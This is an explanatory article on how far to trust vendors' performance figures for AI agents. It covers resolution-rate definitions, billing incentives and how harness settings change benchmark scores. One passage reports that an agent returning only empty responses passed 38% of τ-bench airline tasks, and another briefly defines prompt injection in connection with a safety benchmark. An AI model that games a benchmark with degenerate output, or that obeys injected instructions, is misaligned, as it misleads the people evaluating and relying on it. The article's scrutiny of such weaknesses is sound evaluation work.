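# How far to trust vendors' performance claims for AI agent products

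## What a performance claim for an AI agent says

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose the steps of a task and tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a command line, to carry them out. Companies sell agents that answer customers' questions, repair code, analyse sales records and write reports. An agent product is an agent as sold to customers, and its vendor is the company that sells either the product or the model inside it. Vendors publish figures on how well their agent products work, such as test scores, the share of cases solved, hours saved and safety test results. Many of these figures rest on data that only the vendor can see.

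### Model and harness

An agent product consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of earlier calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to use a tool but cannot run the tool. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages what text it receives at each step, and controls when the agent retries or stops. Some engineers call this software a scaffold, and others use "harness" and "scaffold" for different layers of it.

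Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived. The harness sends the model that message, the shop's refund policy and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then requests a $40 refund, and the harness either issues it or, if the shop has set a lower limit, passes the case to staff. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message or the harness stops it. The closing message alone is weak evidence that the task was done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes what an agent writes at the end ("Your flight has been booked") from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

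Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as the same guide points out, and a vendor can build quite different products on one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but they score differently on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, and its tasks are technical jobs on the command line. A June 2026 table by R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5. Fable 5 comes with a safety filter, and when the filter fires mid-task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

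### The gaps in one sentence

Consider an invented claim of a common type: "Our agent resolves 80% of tickets." A ticket is a customer's request for help, as support software records it. The sentence sounds exact and leaves seven things open:

- The product version. Vendors change products without renaming them. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in July 2026 with an additional cybersecurity filter, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark that Mercor runs. That was about 10 points below the June debut.
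- The tasks. A forgotten password and a disputed charge each make one ticket.
- The success rule, meaning the test that decides whether a case counts as solved. For a ticket, the customer may have confirmed the fix or may just have stopped writing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85.02% if tasks on which another model stepped in can count as passes, and 79.03% if they all count as failures.
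- The denominator, or the set of cases over which the vendor calculates the rate. If 1,000 tickets arrive and the agent takes on 500 and settles 400, the rate is 80% or 40%.
- The setup: the harness, the tools, the spending limit, any human help. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, a change of harness alone moves GPT-5's result on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%.
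- The comparison. Eighty per cent is impressive if the old help page settled 20% of tickets, and much less so if it settled 75%.
- The date. Tickets change with the season and after a bad product launch, and a lead over a rival can vanish with the rival's next release.

Some vendors do give most of these details. Bhol (2025), in *Sales Research Agent & Sales Research Bench*, reported that Microsoft's Sales Research Agent scored 78.2 on a 100-point scale, against 65.2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.1 for OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. The paper gives the date of the run (19 October 2025), the number of questions (200), the subscriptions Microsoft used for the rival products, and the scoring rule. Language models graded every answer on eight dimensions, which Microsoft weighted based on customer feedback.

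These details let a reader question the score. Microsoft wrote the questions and chose the weights. Its own agent connected directly to the sales software, while the other two reached a copy of the data through a connector. The lowest possible grade on each dimension was 20, so the scale runs from 20 to 100. The largest leads came on the four chart dimensions, which make up 40% of the total, so a sales team that doesn't need charts should probably expect a smaller gap. The ranking may well stay the same after accounting for all this.

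### Five kinds of claim

Vendors' claims about agents fall into five kinds, which differ in where the number comes from and who could check it.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks, like Microsoft's 78.2. A deployment metric is a count from live use. For example, Drag's *AI Support Agent Resolution Rates* (2026), itself from a vendor's blog, lists a claim that the customer service agent Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations across more than 12,000 customers. (Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* calls 60% to 80% good for a mature deployment, so the invented 80% is at the top of that range.) A customer story describes one named customer. Drag also lists a claim by Sierra, another vendor, that its agent resolves up to 80% of conversations at the software company Airtable. A productivity figure is an amount of time or money saved. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson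 and colleagues, 2026) found that one vendor had reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" to US local governments. A safety result measures how often an agent does harm or an attack on it succeeds. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest (best) result yet on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

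Outsiders can rerun a benchmark if they can get the tasks. Bhol wrote in October 2025 that Microsoft intended to publish its full test package in the following months. Deployment metrics come from logs that only the vendor and its customers hold, and for a customer story the vendor also picks the customer. Calculating a productivity figure requires estimating how long the work would have taken without the agent.

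Published research gives productivity figures little support. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed 84 papers on testing agents. According to Caban's (2026) summary in *Measurement Without Validity*, 83% of the papers covered technical performance, 30% human-centred evaluation, and only 15% both. According to the review, its sample may not represent industry practice, since companies keep many of their methods private.

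### Reproducibility, validity and transfer

Three separate questions apply to all of these figures. Reproducibility is whether someone else gets the same number from the same test under the same conditions. Validity is whether the number measures what it is claimed to measure. Transfer is whether the result holds on the buyer's own tasks and conditions. In conversation, people tend to merge all three into "is the number real?" and then treat evidence of reproducibility as evidence of validity and transfer too.

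A benchmark score can be reproducible without measuring an agent's skill or showing that the agent would be useful to a business. τ-bench tests agents on conversations with simulated customers, and its airline tasks include requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone can reproduce the 38%, since an empty response is the same every time. But the score doesn't measure skill with airline bookings, because the agent never looked up a ticket or read a rule, and an airline that put it on its website would leave every customer without an answer.

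Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to check, and vendors do well at it on simple tests. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, match those of independent runs. Agent benchmarks have many more parts that can differ between runs, so vendors' scores on them may be less reproducible.

Whether a performance claim is valid depends on its wording. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one account in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this account, "this agent passed the automated tests on 60% of SWE-bench Verified" may be valid even if "this agent can fix 60% of software bugs", based on the same score, is not.

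METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether project maintainers would accept AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark takes real problem reports from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes much as they would review any contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, where a human developer would revise, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is therefore stronger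 evidence that passing the tests doesn't make a fix ready to merge than that agents can't write fixes maintainers would accept.

A valid benchmark result may not hold for a shop whose customers write differently from the benchmark's simulated ones. In an experiment Caban describes, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated shoppers on τ-bench's retail tasks with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Agents also did consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

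Whether a problem is one of validity or transfer depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which uses the terms internal and external validity, gives the example of a test that cuts an agent off after a fixed amount of text. If the claim is about the agent's general ability at cyberattacks, the cut-off makes the score less valid. If the claim is about that agent under that limit, the score is valid but may not hold for someone with a different limit.

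Weaknesses in a test can also multiply. Caban proposes an upper bound on the validity of a whole test:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here $V_1$ is the quality of the tasks, $V_2$ is the realism of the simulated users and $V_3$ is the reliability of the grading. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the test keeps at most 42% of it (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), even though no single stage looks terrible. Caban presents the bound as a heuristic and could not put a number on $V_3$ for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations, so the 42% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real test.

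### False, misleading and empty claims

The claim "Our agent resolves 80% of tickets" is false if the vendor's records show 60% under the vendor's own success rule. It is true but misleading if the records show 80% only for the tickets left after the harness passed the hard ones to staff, and readers assume the figure covers every ticket. Misleading claims like this are often perfectly reproducible, but they are not valid as most people will read them.

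Other claims are true, but a buyer learns very little from them. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to complete. In 21 of them the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. Other vendors gave a number without saying what they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset. The forms are voluntary and cover one part of the market, so the proportions may well differ for large developers with long technical reports. The usual failing in these forms was missing information, and an official reading the one that claimed 90% could not tell whether that figure was also false.

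### Why vendors overstate, and why they test their own products

Benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so a few points can be worth a lot of money. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the FactSheet as publicity, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. But some vendors were reluctant to say much because they feared that public-records laws would let competitors see their answers. Others had built on another company's model and did not know the details requested on the form. A blank answer is therefore weak evidence of a bad result.

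Vendors also benefit from making accurate claims, mainly where customers can notice inaccurate ones. A company that buys a support agent will probably find out within weeks whether it is drawing many complaints, and can decline to renew. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported on a survey of more than 40 customers of AI agents by the research firm CB Insights. Many described a gap between marketing and reality, and nearly half named reliability as a problem. One vendor in the FactSheet study found that sharing more information led to better opportunities with governments.

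Rivals can also check a vendor's claims. Microsoft published its competitors' scores next to its own, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes faults in the kind of coding benchmarks vendors cite. But rivals have their own products to sell and cannot see another company's customer logs. These checks should work best on benchmark scores and on failures that customers run into every day. They are likely to be weakest for safety results, since a serious failure may be so rare that a buyer goes years without seeing one.

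A test is not suspect merely because the vendor ran it. Before release, only the vendor and those it invites have the product, and Anthropic's guide urges developers to test early so that they find failures before users do. The vendor also knows the right configuration. Epoch AI cites a report by the model developer MiniMax of a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI also found that outside hosting companies serve new models noticeably worse than established ones. An outsider's lower score may therefore come from a poor setup rather than the vendor's exaggeration.

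Benchmarks can also be expensive to run. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from August 2026, reports that running ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, cost $20,700 for Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Few buyers will spend that much to check one number, so the vendor, a rival or a well-funded testing organisation has to pay.

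## What counts as success and which cases are counted

Vendors of customer-service agents usually report a resolution rate, the share of customer conversations that count as settled by the agent under a rule the vendor writes. Different rules can give rates tens of percentage points apart for the same month of conversations.

### Rules for counting a success

Under the published rules of Fin, Zendesk and Salesforce, a chat could count as resolved even if the AI agent didn't solve the customer's problem. Suppose a customer opens a shop's chat on Monday because a parcel never arrived. The agent advises waiting two more days, although the courier has lost the parcel. The customer asks one more question, gets the same advice, closes the window and phones the shop on Friday.

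Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, sells an agent of the same name. In April 2025, an employee explained how the company counts resolutions in a thread on its customer forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, started by bosbeest (2025). A "hard" resolution requires the customer to confirm that the answer helped, by pressing a button or typing a reply such as "Yes". A "soft" resolution requires only that the customer leaves and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. The parcel chat therefore becomes a success on Tuesday. Fin cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, according to evidueMaker (2026) in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, but a phone call doesn't reopen the conversation.

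On most messaging channels, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of silence and then uses a language model to assess whether the agent's response was relevant. In its advanced product, the check comes by default two hours after the first message, and the model assesses whether the agent satisfied the request. The model's only input is the text of the conversation, so it can rate advice to wait for a missing parcel as relevant even if the courier has lost the parcel. Zendesk also treats one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so if a customer chats on Monday and has to call about the same problem on Friday, the chat can still count as a success.

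Salesforce's Help Agent has the shortest wait before silence counts as a resolution. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal rule, which Martin obtained from Salesforce executive Prasad Raje. The session needs at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the customer must not have asked for a human (unless the final feedback was explicitly positive). Two hours of silence in chat, or ten minutes on the phone, ends the session and makes it a resolution. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

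Microsoft has a similar rule for agents built in its Copilot Studio. A session counts as resolved if the user gets a closing survey and either answers yes or leaves without answering, according to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*.

Each type of rule lets in some failures and leaves out some successes:

| Rule | Failure that can count as a success | Success that can go uncounted |
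|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms | The customer says yes before trying the fix | The customer is satisfied and leaves without a word |
| Silence for a set time | The customer gives up, or returns by another channel | The customer got help but soon asks for a human about something else |
| Silence plus an AI judge | The answer is relevant but wrong, or the agent promises a refund that never goes through | The judge misreads a good answer |
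| No handover to a human | The customer asks a question and leaves without help | The agent does most of the work and staff finish it |

A metric's name isn't enough to identify the rule a vendor is using. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* defines the deflection rate as the share of queries that never reach a human, including those from people who read a help article and leave. It uses "containment" for conversations with the agent that end without a handover. Salesforce's help site defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover, which Fin would call containment. Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training guide to its product dashboard, calls nearly the same thing deflection. The dashboard also lists sessions as abandoned if they time out, by default after two hours. If that definition and the billing rule both apply to the parcel chat, the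 shop would see an abandoned session on its dashboard but pay for a resolution.

### How many silent customers got help

Counting silent exits as successes can more than double an agent's reported resolution rate. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović counted 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a small competitor of these vendors, between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 13,299 of them without a human (45.9%) and passed 1,662 to staff (5.7%). In the other 14,042 (48.4%), the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting those as successes too would raise Outlearn's rate from 45.9% to 94.3%.

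Jovanović calls the 94.3% a ceiling, since some of those visitors surely left without help. The 45.9% doesn't measure how many customers were helped either, because it counts conversations the agent closed, whether or not the customer was satisfied. Outlearn also benefits if its rivals' numbers look unreliable, and 31% of the conversations came from one month. The gap between the two figures still shows how much the result can depend on the silence rule at one company.

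Fin users who have checked individual conversations disagree about how often it has failed when a customer stops replying. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets at a company that makes photography hardware for theme parks and museums. Fin had marked 16 of 40 tickets as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved 9 of them, which lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, an arithmetic error). But a user in evidueMaker's thread who had audited about 2,000 conversations a month found only a handful of wrong resolutions, and in most of these Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked.

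Both reports come from customers who chose to post, and neither fully describes its method. They may both be right. Bosbeest's customers write in when equipment fails in front of a queue of visitors, and staff often step in. A company that mostly gets questions its help pages already answer should expect far fewer false successes.

Nobody in that thread had measured how many customers return by another channel. One user described a way to do it by exporting the resolved conversations, matching them by email address or phone number with contacts on every other channel over the next 72 hours and seven days, and reading a sample to exclude contacts about new problems. Another pointed out that once agents issue refunds, someone also has to check the payment system.

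### Which conversations go into the rate

Fin changed its denominator in the summer of 2026. Fin uses three rates, which fit together as follows:

$$\text{automation rate} = \text{involvement rate} \times \text{resolution rate}$$

The automation rate is the share of all conversations that Fin resolves. The involvement rate is the share of all conversations that Fin takes part in, and the resolution rate is the share of those it resolves. Until the change, Fin was counted as taking part in conversations where it was active but never had the opportunity to answer. Those conversations no longer count.

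Suppose a business has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 900 of them, cannot answer in 100 of those, and resolves 540.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| Resolution rate | 540 ÷ 900 = 60% | 540 ÷ 800 = 67.5% |
| Automation rate | 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54% | 540 ÷ 1,000 = 54% |

The agent has done the same work, but its resolution rate is 7.5 percentage points higher. In Fin's example, the rate rises from 33% to 50%.

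Fin says the old denominator mixed how well the agent answers with how often it gets the chance. The new one leaves out several kinds of conversation, including those where a customer writes only "Hi", asks for a human before asking a question, or raises a topic that the business has told the agent to pass to staff, and those where the agent has reached a usage limit. Separating these makes sense for someone trying to improve the agent, who can now see why it didn't answer. Fin also announced the change, left billing and the count of resolutions unchanged, and let customers switch between old and new figures on its standard dashboards until 3 August 2026.

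However, the new rate is easier to raise without helping anyone. Suppose the same business notices that Fin resolves only 20 of its 100 billing disputes and tells Fin to pass all of them to staff. Fin now resolves 520 of the 700 conversations it can answer, so its resolution rate rises from 67.5% to 74.3%, while its automation rate falls from 54% to 52%. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would also have fallen, from 60% to 57.8%. Sending the disputes to staff may well be the right decision, but a buyer who sees only the resolution rate will think the agent improved.

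The automation rate is the safer of the two for comparing vendors, because nobody can raise it by excluding hard conversations. It still depends on what counts as success, and it will be low for a business that gives its agent little to do. Fin doesn't state which denominator it used for its advertised 76% average or for the 23% it gives for the launch. Fin's glossary entry *Resolution Rate* divides a support team's resolved issues by all its issues, which gives 54% in the example.

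Six weeks before Fin's change began, Zendesk made a change that could also raise its resolution rate, by adding to the numerator. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes a "verified" resolution, where additional signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome, from a "contained" one, where the agent handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. Before 18 May 2026, only verified resolutions counted towards the rate. Now both do, and the denominator is unchanged. With 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, the rate would rise from 50% to 65%. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, so a buyer can find the stricter count on the bill. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past data, which keeps the trend consistent but means a figure from an old sales presentation may no longer match the dashboard.

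### Salesforce's figures for its own help site

Salesforce runs its Agentforce agent on its own customer help site and uses the results to promote the product. It has published quite different rates for this one site:

- In July 2025, Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025) put the rate "in the 85% range", after more than 1 million conversations. Tableau, which Salesforce owns, gave both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in a single sentence at about the same count.
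- For one week in September 2025, Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* reported over 61,000 requests, of which the agent resolved more than 39,000 (64%) and passed roughly 17,000 to humans (28%).
- A customer story by Salesforce gives about 76%, with only 5% passed to humans. It is undated, but its count of 1.7 million conversations points to autumn 2025.
- In April 2026, Salesforce (2026) gave 63%, alongside a count of 2.6 million conversations.
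- In June 2026, Salesforce announced that the agent had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries.
- Later still, Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution* gave "more than 63%" of over five million conversations.

Salesforce does not explain the differences. The definition, the mix of cases or the agent's performance could each have changed.

A simple decline in performance does not explain the fall from 70% to 63% well. Seventy per cent of 4.3 million is about 3.0 million resolved cases, and 63% of five million is about 3.15 million. If both totals run from the launch, the agent resolved only about 140,000 of the next 700,000 cases, or 20%. Rounding could raise that share somewhat, but a working agent's performance is unlikely to have fallen so far without Salesforce or its customers noticing. More likely, the two figures follow different counting rules, or an "inquiry" and a "conversation"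 are different units. The little Salesforce has published about quality suggests improvement. In its twice-monthly tests on hypothetical questions, the answer-quality score rose from 59% to 67% after a fix in 2025.

The mix of cases changed. In July 2025, using the agent was a choice. Around the end of September, Salesforce removed the site's search bar, which left the agent as the only way to find information, as CX Today's *Salesforce Axes Search In Favor of Agentforce, Users Push Back* reported. People who wanted to look up a document then had to chat, and many of those chats may have ended without a clear result. Salesforce later restored the search. Removing the search bar came too late to explain the 64%, unless Salesforce took that figure from the last days of September.

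Several signs suggest that the definition of resolution varied. Tableau's two rates in one sentence can hardly be the same measure. The rate for the September week also depends on how one treats the roughly 5,000 requests that the agent neither resolved nor handed over. It is 64% if they count as failures, 70% if they are left out of the denominator, and 72% if every request without a handover counts as resolved, which is how Salesforce defines the term. In the same account of its metrics, Salesforce describes them as still evolving and adds a separate one for customers who ask for a human at once. Salesforce doesn't state whether those customers are still included in the resolution rate.

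Changes of definition therefore probably account for part of the fall from 85% to 63%, though we can't tell how much from the published figures. Those figures are poor evidence that the agent got worse, or that it ever solved 85% of customers' problems. Carter (2026) noted in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* that even the 70% figure came with no stated period and no independent audit.

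### When the definition sets the bill

Many vendors now charge for each resolution, so they earn more if a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops replying. Fin's price in the forum threads is $0.99, Jovanović lists $0.75 for Help Scout, and Salesforce charges $2 for its Help Agent. In the worked example, 540 resolutions at $0.99 cost about $535. If 300 of those customers had just stopped replying, a rule that required confirmation would cut the bill to about $238.

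Paying per resolution has advantages for buyers. Salesforce also sells a plan that costs $2 per conversation, whatever the result, so paying $2 only for resolutions is plainly better for the same conversations. A vendor whose agent keeps sending people to staff earns little. But the vendor is paid for whatever counts as a resolution, so it can earn more either by solving more problems or by counting more generously. Fin itself warns in *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* of an "inherent conflict of interest" when a vendor's AI grades the vendor's own work, especially when the grade determines the bill.

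In January 2025, bosbeest complained about a case that the silence rule handles badly. When Fin gave a stressed customer wrong instructions, staff stepped in at once with the right answer. Because the customer had no reason to ask for a human after that, Fin counted a resolution and charged for it. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to watch the customer try the wrong steps first. During a server outage, bosbeest wrote, every quick reply to an affected customer cost about a dollar.

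Intercom, as the company was then called, first recommended better help articles and instructions for the agent. One employee also wrote that customers "shouldn't be charged for the unresolved conversations" and offered to look into specific cases. In May another employee agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement and passed the thread on internally. According to bosbeest, the company had said the rule protected it from customers who might interrupt every correct answer to avoid paying. That risk is real, since buyers also have a financial stake in the count. As a less blunt remedy, another forum user suggested leaving interrupted conversations off the bill and investigating accounts where staff interrupt unusually often.

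On 21 May 2025 the company announced at an event that it would no longer charge for a conversation if a staff member replied after Fin. It then withdrew the announcement. In bosbeest's second thread, an employee called it a misstep and confirmed that the company still charged if the customer got an answer and didn't ask for more help. Bosbeest replied that the promise had appeared on a huge slide next to the chief product officer. The employee apologised and wrote that the company was considering changes to how it measures resolutions.

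Intercom has since moved from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes", which it defines as actions that Fin completes as configured. These now include handoffs to staff. The change may weaken the incentive to count a failed chat as resolved, but buyers may also pay for conversations that their own staff finish.

Zendesk promises that buyers never pay for abandoned chats, because an AI assessment must first confirm that the agent solved the problem. That promise depends on the accuracy of the assessment, which can't detect a lost parcel. Martin reports that Salesforce will give buyers who dispute a bill full transcripts and session counts to show that it applied its rules correctly. Buyers can use those records to reproduce the count, but not to settle whether the rule is valid. Under that rule, the buyer still pays $2 when a customer leaves in disgust without saying anything.

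### What a complete definition must state

Vendors rarely publish enough detail with their rates for readers to tell what counted as a success or which cases were included. When Jovanović read twelve vendors' public pages in September 2026, ten gave a rate, three of those ten defined what counted as a resolution, and none stated how many conversations the rate covered.

A complete statement can be short. For the business in the example, it could read: "In September 2026 we received 1,000 conversations by chat and email. The agent was active in 900 and could answer in 800. We count 540 as resolved because 160 customers confirmed this and 380 asked for nothing more within 72 hours. Of the 540, 45 contacted us again about the same problem within seven days, by any channel."

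From these sentences, a buyer can work out the rate that suits the decision: 67.5% of the conversations the agent could answer, 54% of all conversations, 49.5% after removing repeat contacts, or 16% if only a customer's confirmation counts. The vendor should also state why the agent could not answer in the other 100 conversations, who or what judged the cases where the customer went silent, and whether the same count determines the bill. If the vendor compares the rate with an earlier one, it also needs to say when the counting rule last changed and recalculate the earlier rate under the new rule.

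## How the test setup changes the score

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the success rule in advance, so a vendor has much less room to choose than with a resolution rate. The tester still decides how to run the agent, and those decisions can change the score by tens of percentage points or hardly at all.

### How the settings enter a score

In some benchmarks, a coding agent receives a bug report and has to write a fix that passes a set of tests. The harness first sends the model the report, instructions and descriptions of the tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool.

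The model then looks for the faulty code, and what it finds depends on its tools. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, describes a fault in how the program Ansible handles password hashes. Most agents searched for matching text, found the high-level functions and stopped there. The fix belonged in a low-level function, which an agent with an index of the whole codebase did find. (Joobandi works for Augment Code, which sells that agent.)

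Each step adds to the history, which on a long task can outgrow what the model can read at once. Some harnesses then replace it with a summary (compaction), and others drop the oldest messages. mini-SWE-agent does neither, and in one of Liu and Han's runs, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the history grew too long.

Limits on time and steps can lower an agent's score because an unfinished attempt usually counts as a failure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) stopped every attempt after 15 minutes. The open-source harness OpenCode ran out of time in 5 of 50 attempts with one model and 10 of 50 with another. A buyer who is happy to wait an hour might see a higher success rate.

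Reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts, can change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort but ties with its rivals at the next setting down.

The tester also chooses how many attempts each task gets and what to do with tasks that won't run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

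### One model, two scores

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with fixes that change 107 lines across four files on average, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of it in Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from a leaderboard kept by the vendor Morph.

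The size of that gap is uncertain. Augment Code ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the 731 public tasks and got 49.75%, which is about 4 points above the standard harness rather than 9.5. The two results could differ because of the Claude Code version, the effort setting or the time limit. Augment's own agent came first in the same test, at 51.80%.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives a larger gap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to a statement by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, that Mowshowitz quotes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for the model's predecessor from September 2026:

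| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness (thousands of dollars) | Cost, adapted harness (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

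The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction. The effort setting made little difference in the adapted harness, but in the standard one, raising it from low to maximum added 45 points and cut the cost by about a third, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

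OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July how the test setup had lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens.

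### When the harness matters

Gaps like these are unusual between mature products that run the same model. In a workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. With so few tasks, only the 8-point gap could be distinguished from chance, and only barely.

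Liu and Han's test is larger and better controlled. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and also reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the pass-or-fail result for a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. No harness led consistently. On a set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

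There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The deficit with Qwen is probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when its answer hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts hit the limit without being continued, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit raised the passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

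Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared strong harnesses with weak ones. They started with a bare harness and added summaries, retries and self-checks. The full version raised three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas switching models within one harness changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. A different model came first in each of their three harnesses. But they had picked models with nearly equal leaderboard scores, which partly explains why switching models had a small effect.

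*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases in which the same model was tested in two harnesses, mostly from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project. The median gap between the two scores was 16 points, and a harness built for the kind of test being run beat a general one in 34 of 36 comparisons. Most of the scores come from single runs. For part of the data, Donahue used each model's highest and lowest entries, which makes the gaps wider than a buyer choosing between two decent products should expect.

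Harness effects are therefore large mainly when one harness lacks something the task requires, such as memory between moves or a suitable search tool. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also change the score substantially. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. A buyer should look for this kind of mismatch when a vendor tests its own product against rivals. In Microsoft's test, for example, competitors had to reach the sales data through a connector.

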